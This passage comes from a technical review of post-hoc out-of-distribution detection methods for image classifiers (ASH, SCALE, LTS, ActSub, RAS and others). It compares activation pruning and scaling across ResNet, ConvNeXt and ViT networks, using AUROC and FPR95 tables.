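| ASH-S with exp(r) as the factor | 90 | 22.80 | 95.12 |
| ASH-B | 65 | 22.73 | 95.06 |
| Survivors replaced by random values | 65 | 45.37 | 90.80 |

Pruning alone (ASH-P) reduces FPR95 by 8 points, whereas ASH-S reduces it by 36. The two results use different pruning percentiles, but ASH-P also had a lower AUROC than ASH-S when both pruned the same share of activations.

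In the last row, the researchers replaced each surviving activation with a random number between 0 and 10. This left only the information about which units had survived, yet it worked better than ASH-P, though at a slightly different percentile. The exact sizes of the large activations seem to hurt detection more than they help here, which fits the idea behind ReAct. At the 90th percentile, however, random values gave an FPR95 of 59.35%, slightly worse than energy alone.

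ASH-B also gives all surviving activations the same value, so no single unit can dominate a logit, much as with a very low cap. This may be why ASH-B matches ASH-S without an exponential factor.

Pruning has little effect on classification accuracy until it removes nearly all activations. ASH-P and ASH-S lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.13% to 76.01% with pruning at the 65th percentile, to 74.98% at the 90th, and to 65.0% at the 99th.

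ASH-P also gave modest gains with other networks. It reduced FPR95 from 62.39% to 57.15% with MobileNetV2. With DenseNet-101, FPR95 fell from 26.55% to 23.45% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.45% to 64.53% on CIFAR-100.

On VGG-16, ASH-S lowered FPR95 only from 54.33% to 52.09% when pruning at the 90th percentile, but to 41.49% at the 99th. This may be because most of VGG-16's activations are already zero. If more than 90% of an image's activations are zero, pruning at the 90th percentile removes nothing, so r is exactly 1 and every such image gets the same factor.

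Combining ASH with ReAct gave no further gain on ImageNet-1k, with an FPR95 of 24.88% compared with 22.80% for ASH-S alone. The two methods probably correct largely the same problem, since both reduce the advantage of images with a few very large activations.

### Which activations to prune, and where

ASH prunes by value, not magnitude, so it removes a large negative activation before a small positive one. This makes no difference in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, which has no negative activations. If ASH comes just before a ReLU, the ReLU would remove the negative values anyway, so ASH-P works like a ReLU with a higher cut-off that adapts to each image.

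Djurisic and colleagues also tried training-set thresholds. The table shows average FPR95 for ResNet-50.

| Percentile | ASH-S, per-input | ASH-S, training-set | ASH-B, per-input | ASH-B, training-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 40.49 | 44.24 | 45.43 | 41.70 |
| 95 | 25.97 | 49.94 | 32.64 | 44.38 |
| 90 | 22.80 | 54.74 | 27.58 | 48.25 |
| 80 | 26.59 | 60.84 | 24.04 | 53.63 |
| 70 | 31.64 | 64.68 | 22.39 | 60.19 |

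Per-input thresholds work much better than training-set thresholds, except for ASH-B at the 99th percentile. For capping, the training-set threshold had the larger benefit because identifying unusually large activations requires a fixed reference. ASH-S instead relies on measuring how evenly an image's activations are spread.

With a fixed threshold, r depends on the overall size of the activations as well as on how peaked they are. In the peaked example, a threshold of 1.25 keeps two activations, 2 and 3.5. If all eight activations double, the same threshold keeps three, and r falls from 1.45 to 1.23 even though the activations are equally peaked. With a per-input threshold, r stays the same.

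The layer where ASH is applied also matters. All versions of ASH in the next table prune at the 90th percentile. Within the blocks of ResNet-50, they act just before the last ReLU.

| Position | Version | FPR95 | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ASH | – | 58.41 | 76.13 |
| Penultimate layer | ASH-S | 22.80 | 74.98 |
| Fourth block | ASH-S | 34.69 | 75.83 |
| Third block | ASH-P | 63.38 | 75.36 |
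| Third block | ASH-S | 98.51 | 5.21 |
| Second block | ASH-P | 70.45 | 62.78 |
| First block | ASH-P | 93.55 | 28.57 |

Scaling in the third block ruins both detection and classification, probably because the later layers then receive much larger inputs than they did during training. Only a linear step follows the penultimate layer, so scaling applied there passes directly to the logits.

### The case against pruning

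In *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023; not the team that developed VRA) argue that ASH works because of scaling and that pruning makes detection worse. Their method, SCALE, computes the same factor exp(r) as ASH-S but multiplies all the activations by it without removing any. The percentile only determines which activations go into the second sum in r.

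The argument, like the theory behind ReAct, uses a rectified Gaussian model of activations, with mean μ and standard deviation σ before rectification. By the proposition, if μ/σ is higher for ID than for OOD activations, then for some range of percentiles, a smaller share of the activation sum remains after pruning in ID images than in OOD images.

The reasoning compares two averages. Before pruning, the average activation is

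μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where φ and Φ are again the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With p written as a fraction, the average activation among the survivors is

μ + σC(p), where C(p) = φ(t)/(1 − Φ(t)) and Φ(t) = p.

A fraction 1 − p of the activations survives. With γ = μ/σ, the surviving share of the sum is

(1 − p)(γ + C(p))/(γΦ(γ) + φ(γ)).

The surviving share depends only on the percentile and the mean-to-spread ratio, γ = μ/σ. Xu and colleagues' proof ignores the term σφ(γ), although it makes up half of the average activation at γ = 0.5. Their conclusion still holds with the term included. Differentiating the formula shows that the surviving share falls as γ rises whenever C(p) > φ(γ)/Φ(γ), which is true for every pruning threshold above zero.

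For example, suppose σ is 1 for both groups, γ is 1 for ID and 0.5 for OOD, and the percentile is the 85th.

| | ID | OOD | ID relative to OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 1.08 | 0.70 | 1.6 times |
| Share of the sum that survives | 35% | 44% | |
| Average after pruning | 0.38 | 0.31 | 1.2 times |
| Factor exp(r) | 16.9 | 9.6 | |
| Average after scaling without pruning | 18.3 | 6.7 | 2.7 times |

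Pruning removes a larger share from ID images, which brings the two averages closer together. That larger share also gives ID images a larger scaling factor, so scaling moves the averages apart. Xu and colleagues then assume that the logits and energy scores change in line with the activations.

In their experiments, dropping the pruning step usually improved results. On ASH's own four ImageNet-1k test sets, average FPR95 fell from 22.80% with ASH-S to 20.05% with SCALE. On the OpenOOD sets, AUROC rose from 79.63% to 81.36% for near-OOD images and from 96.47% to 96.53% for far-OOD images. Textures was the exception, where FPR95 rose from 11.93% to 12.93%. This is weak evidence for pruning because many Textures images contain ImageNet-1k objects.

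The factor has to be computed separately for each image. MSP with temperature scaling, which uses the same constant for every image, had an AUROC of only 77.14% on the near-OOD sets and 87.56% on the far-OOD sets.

SCALE's AUROC rises up to about the 85th percentile and then falls. C(p) keeps rising by its formula, from 1.55 at the 85th percentile to 2.06 at the 95th and 2.67 at the 99th, although Xu and colleagues describe it as decreasing at high percentiles and link the fall in AUROC to it. They also argue, more convincingly, that r becomes less reliable because few activations remain in the second sum, only about 102 of 2,048 at the 95th percentile.

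Xu and colleagues also state that SCALE cannot change the predicted class. This is strictly true only if the constants in b are the same for every class, because SCALE multiplies the activations but not those constants. Accuracy on ImageNet-1k was 76.18% both with and without SCALE.

### The mean-to-spread condition in practice

Guglielmo and Masana tested the condition on four OpenOOD setups, all with rectified activations. They found that in three of them, OOD images had the higher mean-to-spread ratio and ID images kept a larger share of their activation sum for most pruning percentiles. They conclude that pruning separates the groups better than scaling does over much of the range.

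The exception appears to be ImageNet-1k with ResNet-50, where OOD images have larger activations at the top ranks than ID images. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, all with ResNet-18, show the opposite pattern. This helps explain SCALE's argument, since Xu and colleagues used ResNet-50 for their main ImageNet-1k experiments.

The same paper gives AUROC for the methods themselves, averaged over all the OOD sets in each setup.

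| ID dataset | Condition | Energy | ASH-P | SCALE | ASH-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Appears violated | 90.00 | 89.47 | 85.18 | 82.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | Appears violated | 80.15 | 80.34 | 81.29 | 81.52 |
| ImageNet-200 | Appears violated | 87.51 | 88.02 | 90.29 | 90.51 |
| ImageNet-1k | Appears to hold | 84.03 | 85.44 | 90.42 | 89.68 |

The condition correctly predicts only four of the eight outcomes, which is no better than guessing. It implies that pruning should hurt only on ImageNet-1k, but pruning helped most there and hurt on CIFAR-10. It also implies that scaling should help only on ImageNet-1k. Scaling did help there and hurt on CIFAR-10, but it also helped on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200.

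The condition is slightly better at predicting the effect of adding pruning to scaling. Going from SCALE to ASH-S lowered AUROC by 0.7 points on ImageNet-1k and raised it by 0.2 points on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, all in the predicted direction. On CIFAR-10, it lowered AUROC by 2.3 points, contrary to the prediction. Differences as small as 0.2 points could come from tuning the percentile separately for each method.

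Scaling can work on CIFAR-10 with other networks. Xu and colleagues found that SCALE reduced FPR95 from 26.55% to 12.57% with a DenseNet-101 and a different group of OOD sets. Guglielmo and Masana likewise suggest that activation patterns depend more on the network than on the dataset.

### What could reconcile the results

In a plot by Xu and colleagues, AUROC falls steadily as pruning alone removes more activations. However, Djurisic and colleagues measured gains for ASH-P with ResNet-50, and so did Guglielmo and Masana. Two separate measurements are better evidence than a single curve, so moderate pruning probably does help this network. The proposition can still be correct, because it leaves out several things that affect detection.

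Comparing only averages ignores how much scores vary within each group. Suppose ID scores average 10 and OOD scores average 7, both with a standard deviation of 3, and pruning lowers the averages to 8 and 5.8 and both standard deviations to 2. ID images lose a larger share of their score, and the gap between the averages shrinks from 3 to 2.2. But if the scores follow normal distributions, AUROC rises from 76% to 78%, because the standard deviations shrink by a larger proportion than the gap.

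Something similar happens with RAS, which gives every image the same set of activation values. On ImageNet-1k, Guglielmo and Masana found that RAS reduced the gap between the average ID and OOD energy scores from 4.85 to 4.39. AUROC still rose by 2.9 points, because the standard deviation of the scores fell from 4.38 to 3.12 for ID images and from an average of 2.48 to 1.87 for OOD images. They did not report the same analysis for ASH-P, so a smaller spread in scores is only a plausible explanation for the effect of pruning.

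The proposition also treats all units alike, but the logits depend on each unit's weights. If the small activations mostly belong to units that matter little to the top class, removing them may hardly change its logit, however much they contribute to the sum. Some of these units have negative weights, so pruning can even raise the logit. The experiment with random values supports this view, since it shows that the choice of surviving units is informative in itself.

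The choice of percentile may explain why scaling helped on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. Guglielmo and Masana found that the surviving share was higher for ID images at most percentiles, but not all. Tuning on validation images could have selected a percentile where the difference was small or reversed.

### Logit scaling

The first author of ASH later dropped pruning as well. Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024), in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced LTS, which leaves the activations alone and multiplies the logits by

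(sum of all activations/sum of the largest 5%)².

The ratio in LTS is r at the 95th percentile, so LTS is very similar to SCALE. Multiplying the logits instead of the activations makes a difference only because it also scales the constants in b. LTS also uses r² instead of exp(r), which grows proportionally faster once r is above 2. Increasing r from 3 to 4 multiplies exp(r) by 2.7 but r² by only 1.8.

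LTS keeps all activations. As in SCALE, the small ones raise the scaling factor, so they count as evidence that an image is ID. ASH, by contrast, was originally motivated by the view that they are redundant.

On the four older ImageNet-1k test sets, LTS and SCALE had almost the same FPR95 with ResNet-50 (19.92% and 20.05%). In the LTS paper, Djurisic and colleagues report a bigger advantage for LTS with MobileNetV2 (32.65%, against 38.04% for SCALE). But another group measured 34.18% for SCALE on the same network and test sets, which would remove most of that advantage.

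### Discarding directions instead of small activations

*Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025), which introduces ActSub, points out that a small activation may still matter to the classifier. If a class has weights (1, 1), the activations (3, 1) and (4, 0) both give a logit of 4. Pruning the smaller activation changes the first logit to 3 and leaves the second at 4. The classifier uses only the part that the two vectors share, (2, 2), and the difference between them doesn't affect the logit.

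ActSub separates these parts with a singular value decomposition of the weight matrix W, which finds perpendicular directions in feature space and ranks them by how much W scales them. The feature vector's component along the highest-ranked directions is its "decisive" part, and the rest is its "insignificant" part. ActSub sets the cut-off so that the two parts have about the same average length on training images.

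The method then computes two scores. It applies SCALE to the decisive part and calculates the energy score. For the insignificant part, it measures the cosine similarity to the insignificant parts of the most similar training images. The final score is the product of the two, with an exponent that sets their relative weight.

The table gives AUROC for ResNet-50 on the OpenOOD sets.

| Method | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
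|---|---|---|
| SCALE | 81.36 | 96.53 |
| ASH-S | 79.63 | 96.47 |
| Decisive part only, with SCALE | 84.90 | 93.58 |
| Insignificant part only | 67.51 | 92.74 |
| ActSub with SCALE | 84.24 | 96.96 |
| ActSub with ASH-S | 84.06 | 96.91 |

Discarding the insignificant directions improves SCALE on near-OOD images but makes it worse on far-OOD images. The discarded part helps detect far-OOD images, so ActSub keeps it and scores it separately.

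ActSub can still prune small activations if it uses ASH-S instead of SCALE. Pruning then makes almost no difference, whereas pruning without ActSub lowers near-OOD AUROC by 1.7 points. This suggests pruning hurts ASH-S partly because the insignificant directions affect which activations count as small. However, ActSub needs training images, so it lacks one of ASH's practical advantages.

### Absolute scaling

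Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026), in *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compute SCALE's ratio from the absolute values of the activations. They designed this for networks with negative activations, and the ratio is the same as in SCALE if no activation is negative. The method keeps every activation.

They also subtract a penalty from the ratio before taking the exponential. The penalty is a constant λ times the negative share of the contributions to the top logit, measured by absolute value. In the first example, the six activations contributed 4, −0.2, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0.1, so the negative share is 0.2/5.3, or about 4%. This share tends to be higher for OOD images, which therefore get a smaller factor. The penalty depends on both the activations and their weights, whereas pruning would remove small activations regardless of their weights.

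In the next table, Kim and colleagues compare AUROC averaged over the OOD sets of each OpenOOD benchmark. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 have no negative activations here, so any gain over SCALE comes from the penalty.

| Method | Smallest activations | Factor | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet-1k, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Kept | None | 89.64 | 83.71 |
| ASH-S | Set to zero | exp(r) | 85.23 | 89.53 |
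| SCALE | Kept | exp(r) | 86.21 | 90.24 |
| LTS | Kept | r² | 78.82 | 90.12 |
| Absolute scaling with penalty | Kept | exp(r − penalty) | 91.62 | 90.65 |

On ImageNet-1k, the four scaling methods score within about one point of one another, and ASH-S, the only one that prunes, ranks last. On CIFAR-10, ASH-S and SCALE do worse than plain energy, and LTS does worse still. The penalty more than offsets this loss, but on CIFAR-100 the method does worse than several basic scores.

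Scaling up the activations can reduce the influence of the lower logits even when no activations are removed. Kim and colleagues prove that, if the constants in b are zero and the top logit is positive, a larger factor increases the top logit's share of the energy score. A factor above 1 shrinks the tail term, as a temperature below 1 does. For the logits (5, 3, 1, 0, −1), a factor of 4.3 reduces the tail term from 0.151 to 0.0002.

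On ResNet-50, scaling raised the top logit's average share of the energy score from 97.6% to 100.0% for ID images and from 92.3% to 99.9% for OOD images. The score after scaling is almost equal to the original top logit times the scaling factor. SCALE, LTS and absolute scaling therefore keep the small activations but remove nearly all of the small logits' contribution to the score, much as top-M truncation with M = 1 does.

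## Networks whose features can be negative

Pruning is based on the assumption that a unit with zero activation is off and one with a low activation is nearly off. This assumption holds in ResNet-50, where a ReLU removes all negative values before the penultimate layer. Many newer networks have no ReLU at that point. Of ten high-accuracy ImageNet-1k networks that Guglielmo and Masana list, only ResNet-152 and RegNet-Y-640 have no negative feature values.

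The size of the negative values depends on the network. EfficientNet, a family of convolutional networks, ends in SiLU, a smooth variant of ReLU whose output never falls below about −0.28. The transformers ViT and Swin end in layer normalization, as does ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of an image's features, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each unit. Negative features can therefore be as large in magnitude as positive ones. GELU, the activation function inside these networks, cannot go below about −0.17, so the large negative values arise in the layers after it.

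### What a percentile cut removes

A large negative activation can be strong evidence for a class, because it raises the logit when multiplied by a negative weight. In an invented example, the top class has weights (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1), and pruning removes half of the activations.

| Treatment | Activations | Top logit |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1.5, 0.4, −0.1, −1, −2.8) | 7.20 |
| Pruning by value | (3, 1.5, 0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 3.95 |
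| Pruning by absolute value | (3, 1.5, 0, 0, 0, −2.8) | 6.55 |

Pruning by value removes −2.8, which contributed more to the logit than any activation except the first, and keeps 0.4, which contributed almost nothing.

The loss is just as large in long feature vectors. If the features follow a standard normal distribution, pruning by value at the 60th percentile removes half of the vector's squared length. If the same features pass through a ReLU first, this pruning removes only 0.4%. Pruning the original features by absolute value would remove 13%.

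Negative values can also push the ratio r, which ASH-S and SCALE use to set their scaling factor, below 1. With non-negative activations, r is at least 1. In the example, all six activations add up to 1.0 and the three kept after pruning by value add up to 4.9, so r is 0.20. If the activation of −2.8 were −4.3, the total would be −0.5 and r would be −0.10. The factor exp(r) would then be 0.90, which shrinks the features instead of enlarging them.

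Layer normalization makes this a problem for every image. Before the learned scale and shift, the features of any image sum to exactly zero. If all units had the same scale, the final sum would be the total of the learned shifts. That total is the same for every image, so it would not reflect how evenly an image's activations are spread, which r should measure. In plots by Kim and colleagues, r is clearly higher for ID images on ResNet-50, but it does not separate the groups on ViT-B/16 and Swin-B and is sometimes higher for OOD images.

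### Results by architecture

Guglielmo and Masana tested the methods on several ImageNet-1k networks. The table shows AUROC averaged over five OOD sets. The last column shows results for their own method, Ranked Activation Shift (RAS).

| Network | Energy | ReAct | ASH-P | ASH-S | SCALE | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.03 | 87.15 | 85.44 | 89.68 | 90.42 | 86.55 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.76 | 84.27 | 63.24 | 56.18 | 59.05 | 83.78 |
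| ConvNeXt-T | 69.36 | 77.87 | 31.68 | 32.59 | 60.10 | 83.31 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 59.36 | 80.85 | 16.89 | 26.86 | 65.22 | 84.86 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.35 | 79.12 | 22.32 | 22.68 | 68.64 | 81.48 |

ASH-P only prunes, so its results show the effect of pruning most directly. It helps on ResNet-50 and hurts on the other four networks. SCALE removes nothing and does less harm, and on ConvNeXt-B it does better than the energy score.

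A random ranking gives an AUROC of 50%, and an AUROC far below that means the ranking is reversed. With ASH-P on ConvNeXt-B, a random OOD image scores higher than a random ID image 83% of the time. Reversing the sign of the score would give an AUROC of 83.11%, well above the 59.36% for energy. But the same reversal would ruin the score on ResNet-50, and an operator without OOD images could not tell which sign to use.

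A possible cause of the reversal is that negative activations tend to support the top class in ID images and oppose it in OOD images. Suppose an ID image has features (2, 1, −1, −2) and top-class weights (1, 1, −1, −1), so its logit is 6. Suppose an OOD image has features (4, 0.5, −0.5, −4) and top-class weights (1, 0, 0, 0.5), so its logit is 2. Setting the negative features to zero changes these logits to 3 and 4, so the OOD image now ranks higher. This explanation fits two findings by Kim and colleagues, that OOD images tend to have more extreme activations on both sides of zero and that a larger share of the contributions to their top logit is negative. Neither study tested the explanation directly.

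Guglielmo and Masana report the methods at their best settings. At a percentile close to zero, ASH-P would be almost identical to energy, so their search probably covered only the high percentiles that suit rectified networks. A lower percentile would limit the damage, mainly because ASH-P would prune fewer activations.

### Why capping still works

ReAct outperformed the energy score in all five networks. Its cap lowers only the highest activations and leaves negative ones unchanged, so it requires no assumption about what a zero activation means.

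VRA also sets low activations to zero. Kim and colleagues' AUROC results, again averaged over five OOD sets, suggest that this step causes the problem. Like BATS, the 2024 method LAPS limits activations to a typical range learned from training data.

| Network | Energy | ReAct | VRA | LAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.71 | 86.92 | 87.69 | 86.34 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 66.60 | 77.71 | 78.33 | 79.41 |
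| Swin-B | 64.20 | 81.47 | 71.80 | 83.22 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 57.63 | 80.10 | 69.10 | 84.76 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.05 | 78.71 | 41.40 | 80.25 |

VRA is slightly better than ReAct on ResNet-50 and on EfficientNet-B1, whose negative values are small. It is 10 to 37 points worse on the three networks with layer normalization. VRA also chooses its cap differently, which may account for some of these differences.

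LAPS beat ReAct on all seven networks with negative features that Kim and colleagues tested. This would be expected if OOD images have both extreme positive and extreme negative values, since ReAct corrects only the positive ones. But LAPS also adapts its ranges to individual units, which could explain its lead too.

The weights matter as much as the architecture. VRA and SCALE both helped slightly on the ViT in Rakotoarivony's tests. That ViT detected out-of-distribution inputs so well with the energy score alone that it was probably trained differently from the ViT-B/16 in these tables.

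### Negative values or layer normalization

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) argue in *CORE* that ASH does poorly on transformers because it needs sparse features, with most units near zero and a few large ones, whereas layer normalization spreads the features evenly. In their tests over eight OOD sets, ASH had an AUROC of 36.8% on ViT-B/16, compared with 79.3% for energy and 81.8% for ReAct. On Swin-B, the figures were 53.4% for ASH, 84.0% for energy and 86.7% for ReAct. They describe ASH's ViT result as close to chance, but an AUROC of 36.8% is well below the 50% expected by chance and means that ASH tended to rank OOD inputs as more in-distribution than the actual in-distribution inputs.

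The two explanations overlap because layer normalization centers the features of these networks on zero. EfficientNet helps to separate them because it has no layer normalization before its classifier. ASH-P still lowered AUROC by 13.5 points on EfficientNet-B0, and SCALE lowered it by 17.7, so the failure does not require layer normalization. Layer normalization does not always make scaling fail either, since Yang and colleagues measured 85.0% for SCALE on their Swin-B, one point better than energy.

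Negative values do not explain every failure of ASH. *AdaSCALE* (Regmi, 2025) tested ASH on RegNet-Y-16 and DenseNet-201, which both end in a ReLU and so have no negative features. On near-OOD images, ASH lowered AUROC from 84.76% to 67.81% on the first network and from 68.68% to 52.30% on the second. Both results are still above 50%, so neither ranking is reversed.

### Repairing the scaling factor

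The simplest fix is to set negative activations to zero when computing the ratio but leave the features unchanged, as LTS, the method that scales logits, does. Kim and colleagues instead compute the ratio from absolute values. In the example with six activations, the absolute values sum to 8.8 and the largest three sum to 7.3, so the ratio is 1.21 instead of 0.20.

They compared the two repairs within SCALE on seven networks. SwinV2-B is a revised Swin, and DeiT3-B and BEiTv2-B are vision transformers with different training recipes. The table gives average AUROC, and the last column shows results with the penalty for negative contributions to the top logit added.

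| Network | MSP | Energy | SCALE | SCALE, negatives set to zero | SCALE, absolute values | Absolute values with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 79.33 | 64.20 | 63.58 | 76.06 | 77.51 | 83.29 |
| SwinV2-B | 81.75 | 72.82 | 51.24 | 76.72 | 81.05 | 85.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.62 | 72.05 | 68.31 | 78.73 | 81.59 | 82.92 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 80.33 | 57.63 | 64.32 | 79.62 | 81.45 | 86.32 |
| DeiT3-B | 83.01 | 77.71 | 80.49 | 80.19 | 80.49 | 83.44 |
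| EfficientNet-B1 | 79.47 | 66.60 | 50.79 | 67.30 | 80.89 | 82.52 |
| BEiTv2-B | 83.81 | 78.72 | 66.84 | 75.38 | 81.17 | 86.00 |

Absolute values worked better than zeros on every network, so the size of the negative activations is useful information. The repair leaves layer normalization in place, which suggests that the signs were the main problem for scaling. It did not change AUROC on DeiT3-B, where the ratio separated ID from OOD images less clearly after the repair. Kim and colleagues removed no activations, so they did not test whether pruning by absolute value would work.

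The energy score is a weak baseline for these networks. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) beat scaling with absolute values on four of the seven networks, and only the version with the penalty beat MSP on all seven.

Part of the weakness comes from the small logits. In the same tests, using only the largest logit raised AUROC over energy by 16 points on ConvNeXt-B, 8 on Swin-B and 5 on ViT-B/16, but by only 0.3 on ResNet-50. The gain on ConvNeXt-B is about two thirds of the gain from scaling with absolute values. The networks also differ in training, so negative features may not be the cause. With Yang and colleagues' weights for ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, using only the largest logit gained only about one point, and the ViT that Liu, Lochman and Zach tested did slightly better with all its logits.

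AdaSCALE keeps the ratio but chooses a different percentile for each image. It makes a tiny change to a few pixels and measures how much the largest activations shift. These shifts tend to be larger for OOD images, so they get a lower percentile and a smaller scaling factor. On ViT-B/16, Regmi measured AUROCs of 73.14% on near-OOD and 86.83% on far-OOD images, compared with 56.18% and 72.32% for SCALE. The method takes 2.9 times as long as SCALE, or 1.6 times if it picks the pixels at random.

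Methods that compare features with training data still perform better on most of these networks. On ViT-B/16, Kim and colleagues measured 86.77% for the Mahalanobis score and 82.92% for their own method. On ResNet-50, their method did better, with 90.65% compared with 66.58% for the Mahalanobis score.

### Ranked Activation Shift

RAS replaces each image's sorted activations with a reference profile, the average sorted activations of ID images, so it needs neither thresholds nor ratios. Each unit receives the profile value at the same rank as its original activation.

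Suppose two ID images have activations (3, −1, 0.5) and (−2, 2, 1). Sorted, they are (3, 0.5, −1) and (2, 1, −2), which average to the profile (2.5, 0.75, −1.5). RAS then changes a new image's activations from (−4, 6, 1) to (−1.5, 2.5, 0.75). The units keep their order, but both extremes move closer to zero. In a ViT, RAS acts on the class token, the feature vector passed to the classifier.

Sorting adds little computation, and a forward pass with RAS took 6% longer than one with energy alone. Accuracy stayed at 81.14% on ViT-B/16 and fell slightly on ResNet-50, from 76.17% to 76.04%. Using a separate profile for each predicted class brought no improvement.

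RAS had the best AUROC in the architecture table on both ConvNeXt networks and ViT-B/16. ReAct was slightly better on EfficientNet-B0, and SCALE was almost four points better on ResNet-50. The advantage of RAS over ReAct is larger in FPR95, where RAS had 45.29% and ReAct 64.06% on ConvNeXt-B, and RAS had 55.19% and ReAct 66.15% on ViT-B/16. AdaSCALE had a slightly higher AUROC than RAS on ViT-B/16 (82.43%) but a higher FPR95 (56.73%).

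RAS also works with truncated scores. It raised GEN's AUROC on all four OpenOOD benchmarks, for example from 84.60% to 85.89% on ImageNet-1k. But with the ViM score, it lowered AUROC on ImageNet-1k from 84.29% to 82.47%.

To see which changes matter, Guglielmo and Masana tested one version that only raises activations below the profile and another that only lowers those above it. The table compares their effects on the energy score. The gap is the average ID score minus the average OOD score, and the spread is the square root of the sum of the two groups' variances.

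| ID dataset | Activations changed | Gap | Spread | Gap divided by spread | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | None | 4.85 | 5.03 | 0.96 | – |
| ImageNet-1k | Low ones raised | 4.94 | 4.59 | 1.08 | +2.17 |
| ImageNet-1k | High ones lowered | 4.31 | 3.83 | 1.13 | +2.01 |
| ImageNet-1k | Both | 4.39 | 3.64 | 1.21 | +2.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 3.13 | 2.27 | 1.38 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Low ones raised | 2.58 | 1.92 | 1.34 | +0.13 |
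| CIFAR-10 | High ones lowered | 2.60 | 1.77 | 1.47 | +1.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 2.01 | 1.52 | 1.32 | +0.20 |

Each change helped on average on all four OpenOOD benchmarks, and combining them helped most on three. Raising low activations is the opposite of pruning them, so its success on ResNet-50 is hard to reconcile with the idea that small activations are just noise to delete. Guglielmo and Masana did not run this test on networks with negative features, where RAS has its largest advantage.

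They attribute the improvement mainly to the smaller spread of the scores, the same kind of noise reduction that comes from removing small logits. A smaller spread helps little if the gap shrinks as much. On CIFAR-10, full RAS reduced the spread by 33% and the gap by 36%, and AUROC hardly changed.

Some of this noise is variation in the length of the feature vector, which RAS makes the same for every image. With the Mahalanobis score on a Swin network, rescaling all vectors to the same length reduced FPR95 from 52.4% to 38.9%, and RAS reduced it slightly more, to 37.6%. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, rescaling alone reduced it from 79.5% to 72.9%, while RAS reduced it to 50.0%, so the distribution of values within the vector mattered more there.

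That distribution can also be informative. RAS gives every image the same r, so it discards the difference that SCALE uses. This probably explains much of SCALE's lead on ResNet-50.
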